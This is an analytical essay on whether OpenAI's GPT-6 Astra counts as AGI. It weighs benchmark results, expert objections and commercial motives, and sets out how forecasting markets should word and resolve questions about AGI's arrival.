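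The organisers had set the pass mark at 30 percent, based on Turing's prediction that, by about the year 2000, machines would fool an average questioner at least that often in a five-minute conversation. But Turing was predicting how fast the technology would improve, and had not said that a machine reaching 30 percent would count as intelligent. The boy's age and nationality also made it easier for judges to excuse the program's strange answers. Critics mainly objected that fooling a third of the judges for five minutes proved very little.

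A more serious claim came in 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay arguing that AGI already existed. The language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas still defends this view. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On this view, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Predicting the next word of any text takes a lot of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

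By this definition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is certainly AGI. But much weaker models also met the definition three years earlier, so AGI did not arrive with Astra's release.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted this with recent papers in which researchers said AGI had not been achieved and proposed new ways to measure it. Huang's definition was modest. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia.

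### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he expected people to look back and say AGI was created at about this time, and that he added "I think it might be about this model". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes his most direct statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

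Brockman was vaguer before the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", without saying which. He said OpenAI had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

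News reports turned these remarks into different claims. Constantin (2026) attributes the claim to Brockman in the headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Franzen (2026) attributes it to OpenAI in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, where the company supposedly said that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Fried reported both that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that he said people could eventually see Astra as its arrival.

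OpenAI's president, Brockman, said he believed AGI had arrived, but the company didn't formally declare it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and mentions AGI only in the name of a test. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

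Shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, though he also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

Huang was the least equivocal. On 6 September he posted "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team." The full post, reproduced in Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, also says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems and that 400,000 more processors were coming. He didn't repeat his billion-dollar definition or offer a new one. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. The two may not disagree about AGI, since someone who thought it had arrived might have more reason for caution.

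### Astra's test results

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold, and that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

The proposed tests differ widely. One, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, which a language model can't attempt without a robot. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain. For the Lovelace and Turing tests, the society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. The society also discusses a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which OpenAI released within days of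 the AGI claims. A stronger internal model produced that solution, and Astra only formalised and checked it. The society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

The most discussed result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, because the model was run in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

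| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping the reasoning raised Astra's score much more than increasing the effort did. When the reasoning was kept, Astra scored 96.7 percent even on the lowest effort setting, well above its best result in the standard harness.

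The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. The higher score is also reasonable to defend, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a harness that discards the model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage no human player has. The higher score, 99.9 percent, is probably more useful for judging what the whole product can do. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it, which Astra failed to do.

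ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among those who finished. Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

OpenAI's previous model had scored 7.8 percent in July. Other companies soon caught up with Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent by 10 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent a week later. Anyone who counts Astra as AGI because of this test should therefore count models from at least three companies as AGI.

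ARC Prize warns against that conclusion. When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after testing Astra it wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra has shown this for one kind of game.

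Astra's other scores are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which covers professional work, and 59.3 percent on a test of computer use called Agents' Last Exam. A person who could solve nearly all of those mathematics problems would probably complete more than two-fifths of the professional tasks. Astra also wasn't clearly the most capable model on the market. In OpenAI's own table, it scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. The table leaves out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks.

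Some of the company's figures also changed after publication. *Fortune* compared archived copies and found five altered numbers, according to The Next Web. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent on launch day and later back to 4.2. These changes are a reason to rely more on results that outsiders obtained themselves, such as ARC Prize's.

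### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The complaint about definitions is fair, since Huang gave none and listed only chips and dates. Huang also cited no evidence, but "no evidence" is too strong as a description of the wider case for Astra, which has plenty.

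*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI and then turned to ten harder requirements from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence. But Marcus made that bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, in 2024, so he didn't invent the requirements in response to Astra.

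Forrester had published its own criteria in August 2025, which protects it from the same accusation. It described a first stage of "competent" AGI and now says that Astra just about reaches it. Astra wrote its own software tools during the ARC-AGI-3 games, which meets the tool-building requirement. It also learned as it played, but "the learning dies with the run". Collaboration was the weakest of the three abilities, because Astra doesn't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. Forrester's criteria are very undemanding, though writing them down in advance is good practice. The first stage only requires a system to work in a specific domain under close supervision, and many people would hesitate to call such a system general.

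Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra cannot. His objection is useful because someone could check it. It also sets a very high standard, since a system could outperform people at nearly every job and still fail at a few things that children find easy.

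Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The company's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with what tools. She doesn't believe Astra has reached AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Taken literally, though, that would also mean no one can say Astra falls short.

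Other researchers think current models lack something essential. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less than the whole internet. Astra partly answers this objection because it needed few actions to learn each game in ARC-AGI-3, but it had already been through an enormous training run. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of study, has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He finds no creative spark in it. However, matching an accomplished researcher at greater speed would satisfy several definitions of AGI, so his complaint seems to concern something beyond human-level competence.

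The economist Basil Halperin raises the problem of reliability in Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. The test is only weak evidence about Astra because it used a different model.

Halperin also proposes looking at real interest rates, interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise them by about a point. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10 percent a year, real rates should be close to 10 percent, but they are far below that. This is a sensible test of whether investors expect explosive growth, but it can't show whether Astra meets a definition of AGI that doesn't mention growth.

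### Which definitions Astra meets

The verdicts in this table follow from the test results and from what each definition requires.

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, but so did models in 2023 |
| Competent in a specific domain under close supervision (Forrester's first stage) | Barely, in Forrester's own judgement |
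| Creates a business worth a billion dollars, even briefly (Huang in March) | Nobody has shown this |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown, and weak scores on some professional tasks count against it |
| Matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Disputed; it is far better at mathematics but keeps little of what it learns |
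| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Shown only for one kind of game |
| Matches all human cognitive abilities (Walsh) | Not shown, and Walsh expects simple failures |

Roytburg describes the definition based on a well-educated adult as widely cited. Whether a model meets the charter's definition depends largely on whether "economically valuable work" includes physical work. If it does, a model that runs only on computers is unlikely to outperform people at most of that work, even if it handles spreadsheets very well.

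### How the dispute differs from cold fusion

In 1989 scientists disagreed about whether the excess heat existed. Astra's abilities are much easier to confirm. ARC Prize ran the model itself, reported the costs and settings, and has published its testing software. Outsiders can also try the model on their own tasks.

More testing would have helped settle the argument over cold fusion, but it can settle only part of the argument over AGI. Suppose two people agree that a model completes 60 percent of some set of professional tasks without help, but one thinks AGI requires 50 percent and the other thinks it requires 95. If a laboratory repeats the test and gets 60 percent again, neither has reason to change their mind, because the result is equally likely on both views (a likelihood ratio of 1). They could still agree about when a model will reach 95 percent.

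In his work on verbal disputes, David Chalmers describes a way to tell whether two sides are arguing about a word or about facts. They stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. Without the word "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and Bach could probably agree that language models can attempt almost any task put to them in words, and that the models need vast amounts of text to learn how. They would then disagree mostly about which of these facts matters more. Walsh and an enthusiast for Astra would still disagree about facts, because they would expect different results if someone gave Astra and a group of eight-year-olds the same simple tasks.

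Breadth and reliability are therefore partly questions of fact. Researchers can measure how often Astra needs help on a three-hour task, but they have to choose how much help a system can need and still count as AGI.

AI abilities have also improved quickly, whereas the heat from cold fusion cells hadn't grown after more than a decade of work. A model that falls short of a strict definition this year may meet it next year. If AI keeps improving, people with different definitions may eventually agree that AGI exists but still disagree about when it arrived.

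### Reasons to declare AGI early or late

Huang had an obvious commercial motive. His post advertised Nvidia's chips, and TechSpot thought he sounded as if he were "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips", a conflict of interest that Marcus also raised. This motive makes the announcement weaker evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. Huang had also declared AGI twice before, by *Fortune*'s count. If the chance that he would praise a model like Astra this way was 90 percent if it were AGI and 80 percent if it were not, his post has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

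The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the *Financial Times* presented Astra as arriving ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public. That sale would give OpenAI a financial reason to want investors to think it had reached AGI, the goal it was founded to pursue.

Share prices after the claim are hard to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, the cloud company CoreWeave rose 15 percent and SoftBank rose 2 percent, while Nvidia fell 2 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead. Investors could believe OpenAI was ahead without believing that AGI had arrived.

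Contracts used to provide a stronger motive. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a trigger tied to AGI, and both companies had a financial interest in whether AGI was declared because a declaration could have changed what each was entitled to. A later version of the agreement gave that decision to an expert panel. Once the trigger was gone, Brockman could speak more freely, but his words also became less informative because he no longer risked a legal dispute by using terms loosely.

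Companies also have reasons to delay acknowledging AGI. If a company says it has built AGI, regulators and the public may ask whether it should release the system, and OpenAI had already delayed Astra for extra safety testing because of the model's hacking abilities. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it. That gives OpenAI a reason to be slow to recognise a rival's success.

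Those who judge these claims have interests too. Marcus has a public bet against rapid progress. Forrester invites clients to book guidance sessions on what AGI means for their plans. ARC Prize builds its tests to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, and would need a new purpose if that gap closed. It still published the 99.9 percent score and called it "a major milestone worth celebrating", which makes its refusal to call Astra AGI more credible.

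## Wording a forecasting question about the arrival of AGI

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition, so a forecasting question about AGI has to replace the word with a criterion a resolver can check. Question writers have mostly used announcements, test results, economic effects or expert judgment. Each of these measures something different, though readers may take a forecast on any of them as "the odds of AGI".

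### Announcements

Polymarket runs a question on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules, under which the answer is "yes" if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence". The main source for settling the question is OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". On 3 June 2026 the price was 12 percent, with only about $78,000 traded in total.

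Kalshi's shorter rule, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, is that the market pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", with the "outcome verified from OpenAI". In April, the market priced an announcement before 2027 at 15 percent, before 2028 at 26 percent and before 2030 at 44 percent.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare* (2025) asked whether an official speaking for a national government would announce, by 31 July 2026, that the government or an organisation in its country had achieved AGI. Its unusually thorough rules exclude companies' own claims, remarks in a personal capacity and casual phrases such as "this is practically AGI". A French minister's statement that the United States had AGI would not count, because the claim must be about the official's own country.

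All three questions measure whether someone will say a particular thing, which is only loosely connected to what the machines can do. Suppose one forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that OpenAI builds AGI by the deadline and a 30 percent chance that it would then say so plainly. Another sees a 10 percent chance that it builds AGI, but an 80 percent chance that it would say so. If both also allow a 5 percent chance of an announcement without AGI, both arrive at 12.5 percent:

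0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125

A price of 12 percent therefore can't tell us which of them the traders agree with.

A company can meet an announcement criterion by issuing a press release that calls an ordinary model AGI. It can also build AGI without meeting the criterion, if it says nothing or uses another name. The RAND rules don't count a declaration of "superintelligence" unless it also uses the term AGI, so the question would still have resolved "no" if a government had announced superintelligence without using that term.

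These criteria also become less reliable over time, because the reasons for using the word "AGI" change. The word no longer has contractual consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, as it once did. In 2026, a press briefing closed with a statement that would have been a major legal event in 2024.

A question about whether someone will announce AGI is easy to resolve when nobody makes such a claim. Metaculus had no apparent trouble resolving "no" on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that it was AGI. These questions are harder to resolve when someone makes a partial or ambiguous claim.

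### Tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions, an easier one about a "weakly general" AI system and a harder one about a "general" system. Each lists four tests, and a single system has to pass all of them.

| Question | Condition | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a typed Turing test of the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to (the Winograd challenge) | Met |
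| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the exam pages | Met, on a lenient reading |
| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Outstanding |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | Outstanding |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions | Outstanding |
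| General | Average 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects | Met |
| General | Solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Probably met |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four conditions for weakly general AI as met, with only the Atari game left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he counted the Turing test as met by GPT-4.5, but this part of his count is doubtful. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus' administrators had also noted that judges in past Loebner contests asked trick questions, so holding a friendly chat wouldn't be enough to pass.

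The contest no longer takes place, so nobody can settle the matter by entering a model for the prize. One version of the SAT condition allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Nobody outside the company that trained the model could check this, and if the model was trained on much of the internet, its training data probably included more than ten.

The Atari condition may be unmet mainly because few people care about it. Game-playing programs beat *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play and could do nothing else. Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people need, so it might well meet the condition. But somebody has to run the test and publish the result, and an AI company gains little by beating a game from the 1980s.

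The forecasts fit this explanation. In October 2025 the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed medians of 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. On 26 October 2026 the Metaculus medians were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The harder question's median had become earlier by more than two and a half years, and the easier one's by about six weeks. If ability were the only obstacle, a year of rapid progress should have moved both substantially.

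It is also odd that on 26 October forecasters put a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of this may come from forecasts that people hadn't updated. It could also be reasonable, since the general question uses the day the successful system was first publicly described, even if the judgment comes later. If the weakly general question works the same way, a model already on sale could still be judged to qualify.

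The model car requirement is probably delaying the general question's resolution. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, attributed the limited use of robots outside industry to their brittleness and poor generalisation. It also described work by Anthropic in which better general-purpose models controlled robots better, without any special effort to improve that skill. Even an AI that could do every office job would not meet the requirement until someone connected it to capable robotic hands.

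Requiring several conditions at once makes a late date more likely. If each of four independent conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met by some year, the chance that all four are met by then is only 41 percent. The real conditions are surely correlated, but the date still depends on whichever one is met last.

Yet a system could also pass all four tests and still fall short of AGI. The tasks are short, so a model might complete them but be unable to run a project for a month, as most professional work requires. The rules are also lenient in places. They require a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test but accept a single demonstration. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the first system to pass would not deserve to be called AGI at 76 percent, though this figure comes from a handful of traders betting play money.

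The general question can resolve without any tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies an older version of the rules, lists three routes, "whichever comes first": a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts chosen by the author. The second route lets an announcement resolve a question about test performance.

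The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage uses a longer list. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and characters, and summarise it accurately.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
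5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check.

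Brundage stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, with the money going to charity, so Brundage needed to be at least 91 percent sure of winning to expect to break even. The pass mark is high enough that a system that perfectly did all seven tasks below the level of a major prize, but no others, would still lose the bet for Brundage. The list is good for exposing an exaggerated claim, but it is a poor test of ordinary human intelligence because very few people could write a Pulitzer-quality book.

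Task 10 now looks achieved, given the formal proofs of 2026. Task 9 is harder to judge, although its wording seemed clear when the two men wrote it. AI played a large part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude. Someone would have to decide whether a proof can be "Nobel-quality" and how much human help counts as "little".

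Over time, some tests disappear, like the Loebner Prize, or fall out of use, like APPS, whose scores AI companies now rarely report. Others become too easy. In October, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027 to be 96.5 percent, and ARC Prize was already considering what should follow ARC-AGI-3.

### Effects on work and output

An effect criterion depends on how AI changes the world, not on what anyone says or how a model scores. It might require that AI do half of the paid work people did in 2025, or that world output grow by 10 percent in a year. Such a criterion is attractive because people mostly care about AGI for what it would do to their lives. OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", resembles an effect criterion, but it describes what a system can do rather than how widely people use it.

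The economy can change for reasons other than AGI, however. A recession lowers employment, and the recovery from a pandemic can raise growth sharply. Many programs that are each good at one thing could also automate half of all office work without any of them being general.

AGI might also exist for years before the statistics show it, because firms need time to reorganise and regulators may limit what they can do. Metaculus has questions on the state of the world five years after AGI. Its forecasters' median for annual growth in world output is 7.4 percent, with a quarter of the probability below 3.4, which is not far from ordinary growth. By their own estimate, then, a question that required 10 percent growth would probably still stand at "no" five years after AGI had arrived. They also expect only 39.7 percent of Americans of working age to have jobs by then, compared with roughly 60 percent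 in recent years. (Between 28 and 35 people answered these questions, so the figures are rough.)

A forecasting question needs a named source even for a simple economic quantity. One tournament question put AI revenue at about $4.5 billion for the end of 2024, while other reports put it at about $6.4 billion. Revenue a year later was about $30.5 billion, so it had grown nearly sevenfold or nearly fivefold, depending on the starting figure.

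Criteria based on AI's economic effects stay usable longer than tests, because governments will presumably still publish employment figures in 2040. Their weak point is the phrase "economically valuable". Once a machine can do a task for a few cents, people stop earning wages from it and its share of the economy shrinks. A criterion based on the current value of work could therefore become harder to meet as AI advances. Using the list of occupations and their weights from a fixed year prevents this.

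### Expert judgment

Question writers can also rely on human judgment. The Manifold question about Metaculus' rules resolves on whether its author feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. If the author is unsure, a poll of a few AI safety researchers may decide. As a rough guide, the author asks whether the system needs only more computing power and resources to run a company or develop a medicine, or whether something fundamental stops it.

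If a question is resolved by expert opinion, the answer depends heavily on which experts are asked. A panel led by Blaise Agüera y Arcas would have said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, while one led by Gary Marcus would say today that it hasn't. A survey of several hundred researchers is less sensitive to who takes part, but its result still depends on how the question is worded. If the survey asks "Is this AGI?", respondents will each have to decide what the term means. Asking whether a system could replace a typical accountant for a month would get more useful answers.

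Experts may decide that AGI has arrived after an impressive launch, before anyone has tried the system on long projects. They may also keep refusing to call a system AGI when it does everything they once asked for, because each achievement looks less like intelligence once a machine can manage it. But expert judgment is the best way to handle problems that make a list of tests unworkable. For example, a panel can accept an equivalent to the Loebner Prize, which no longer exists, whereas a literal reading of the rules would leave the question open forever.

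Vague criteria can last for a while because traders supply their own definitions, so people betting on the same market may be betting on different events. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader called the Metaculus version "useless" and was content with a "drop-in remote worker", meaning an AI that could take over a job done from home. They assumed the market would resolve as "yes" only once AGI was obvious to ordinary people. The market's draft rules for its Turing test were also subject to change "to better match the spirit of the question".

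### What Astra's launch would have settled

Applying every criterion to the same week in September 2026 shows how far apart they are. The forecasts below are from the dates given.

| Question | Deadline and forecast | Answer from Astra's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI | End of 2026; 12% on 3 June | Unclear, but "no" is the better reading |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | Before 2027, 2028 or 2030; 15%, 26% and 44% in April | Probably no |
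| RAND: a government declares AGI | 31 July 2026; closed on 1 August | No |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Open on 26 October; median September 2027 | Not yet |
| Metaculus: general AI | Open on 26 October; median November 2030 | No |
| Marcus–Brundage: eight of ten tasks | End of 2027; running | Probably not yet |
| Effect: AI does half of 2025's paid work | Invented example | No |
| Judgment: experts call Astra AGI | Invented example | Depends on the experts |

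Polymarket's question is the hardest to resolve. Greg Brockman was clearly an official representative, since he is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its launch briefing. He said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there". A holder of "yes" shares could also cite Constantin's summary that OpenAI's president said Astra "qualifies as AGI".

But the rule requires an announcement that OpenAI has created AGI, and Brockman avoided making one, even when a reporter asked about a formal declaration. Siegler records that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) concluded the next day that OpenAI "did not officially declare" AGI and that Brockman had claimed people might one day see this as the start of an era.

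The clause about credible reporting makes a case like this harder to settle, although it was meant to help. Reporters who had heard the same briefing disagreed about what it amounted to, so there was no consensus to consult. Three months earlier, ClearMarket had given the question a C for clarity, partly because it relied on several sources and had no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

Kalshi's rule is easier to apply because it counts only statements from OpenAI, whose written announcement never says that Astra is AGI. Jensen Huang made the plainest statement when he congratulated OpenAI on AGI's arrival, but it doesn't count on either site because he runs Nvidia. Even with a later deadline, his statement wouldn't have met RAND's criteria. A US cabinet secretary would have met them by formally repeating his words about OpenAI, without learning anything new about the model.

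Astra's test scores do little to resolve either Metaculus question, because neither question mentions ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath. Brockman expressed optimism but did not say that Astra could assemble a model Ferrari. A question that did mention ARC-AGI-3 could still have been ambiguous. If it had asked for a score above 90 percent without naming the harness, Astra's score of 62.7 percent would have meant "no" and its score of 99.9 percent "yes".

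### Drafting a better question

**Naming the event.** A writer should first describe what has to happen without using "AGI". If the event of interest is a company's use of the word, the title should make plain that the question is about the company's statement. "Will OpenAI say it has built AGI?" is a reasonable question, and readers are unlikely to mistake its market price for a forecast of what AI can do.

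A forecasting question should specify whether the date that counts is when the system arrives or when judges recognise it. Suppose a company describes a system on 15 December, the deadline is 31 December, and judges confirm in March that the system qualifies. Metaculus' rule for general AI would count the December date, but under a rule based on the date of the verdict, the question would resolve "no". Either rule is workable, but a question about arrival should leave time after the deadline for testing.

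A question about whether a company has claimed AGI needs to specify who can make the claim and how. In 2024 an OpenAI employee claimed that the company had already achieved AGI, and a loosely worded question would have left people arguing about whether that counted. Manifold's *AI singularity props* has a better rule for Elon Musk's company xAI. It requires an official statement by authorised representatives, such as Musk on the company's blog or verified account, "explicitly claiming that xAI has achieved or developed AGI". A writer could add that personal beliefs, predictions and talk of an "AGI era" don't count, which would clearly have ruled out Brockman's remarks.

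Robotics, conversation and professional work should have separate questions, so that slow progress in one doesn't hide fast progress in the others. Metaculus did this for one condition in *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), where forecasters could predict MMLU scores without also thinking about model cars. Asking an easy and a hard version of the same question also helps. In each of five areas, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs a task that the author thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing within the year with one at 20 percent.

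**The question should fix the test conditions and provide for a replacement test.** One task in *Hurtling through 2026* was to play *Pokémon*, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as an ordinary ten-year-old. Developers could not fine-tune the model for the game and had to use a general-purpose harness, which rules out a program built for the game. The question may also need to limit cost. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. For any test that might disappear, the rules should name a replacement or specify who chooses one and by what standard.

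**Question writers should set a date for reviewing the rules**, because unplanned changes cause trouble. The older rules for Metaculus' general question required a system to score at least 75 percent on every MMLU subject and average 90 percent overall. By March 2026, only the average remained, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The change was probably sensible, since some of the test's official answers are wrong, and enough of them in one subject could keep a perfect system below 75 percent. But Manifold's version still had the old text, although it was meant to resolve by the same criteria, so a system could now qualify under one version and fail the other.

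A question written this way might read as follows.

A forecasting question could ask, "Will an AI system match professionals at computer-based work by 31 December 2029?" The answer is "yes" if practitioners judge one AI system's work to be at least as good as a professional's on at least 90 of 200 tasks, including at least 14 of the 40 in each of five fields: law, accounting, software, engineering design and office administration. When the question opens, the site names a panel of five people, who choose the tasks from paid work completed in 2026 that took a professional one to five days, and keep them secret. The system gets the same instructions, files and software as the professional, with no human help and no training on these tasks. Testers may use any general-purpose harness, but running the system must cost no more than the professional's fee. The judges do not know whose work they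 are reading. The system's arrival date is the day its developer first describes the tested version in public, which must be on or before the deadline. The panel then has until 31 December 2030 to finish testing. Claims by companies, governments or experts that a system is or is not AGI do not affect the answer. If the tasks leak, the panel uses a sealed second set with the same mix of fields and lengths, and if a panel member leaves, the others appoint a replacement from the same field. Each December the panel may correct faulty tasks and clarify the wording, but it must publish every change and may not alter the pass marks. If nobody can run the test, the site annuls the question.

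A pass mark of 90 out of 200 is reasonable for matching professionals, because a second professional of equal skill would win only about half of such comparisons. If there are no ties, a system exactly as good as the professionals in all five fields would pass nearly nine times in ten, while one with only a 40 percent chance of winning each comparison would pass less than one time in ten. If the question instead required winning half the comparisons in every field, the equally skilled system would have only about a 6 percent chance of passing, because it would need a good result in all five fields at once.

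## Settling a question when the arrival is disputed

Even a carefully worded question about AGI may need someone to judge the answer. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, traders who held "yes" on Polymarket's OpenAI question and those who held "no" could both quote Greg Brockman in their favour. Forecasting sites differ widely in who makes such decisions, which may take anything from an hour to many months.

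### Who decides

Metaculus administrators decide how questions resolve, following the written criteria even where the background text conflicts with them. For questions that could be among the most important 1 percent on the site, Metaculus may appoint a Resolution Council, one or more named people authorized to choose the answer that best fits the criteria. If a member becomes unavailable, Metaculus may pick a replacement.

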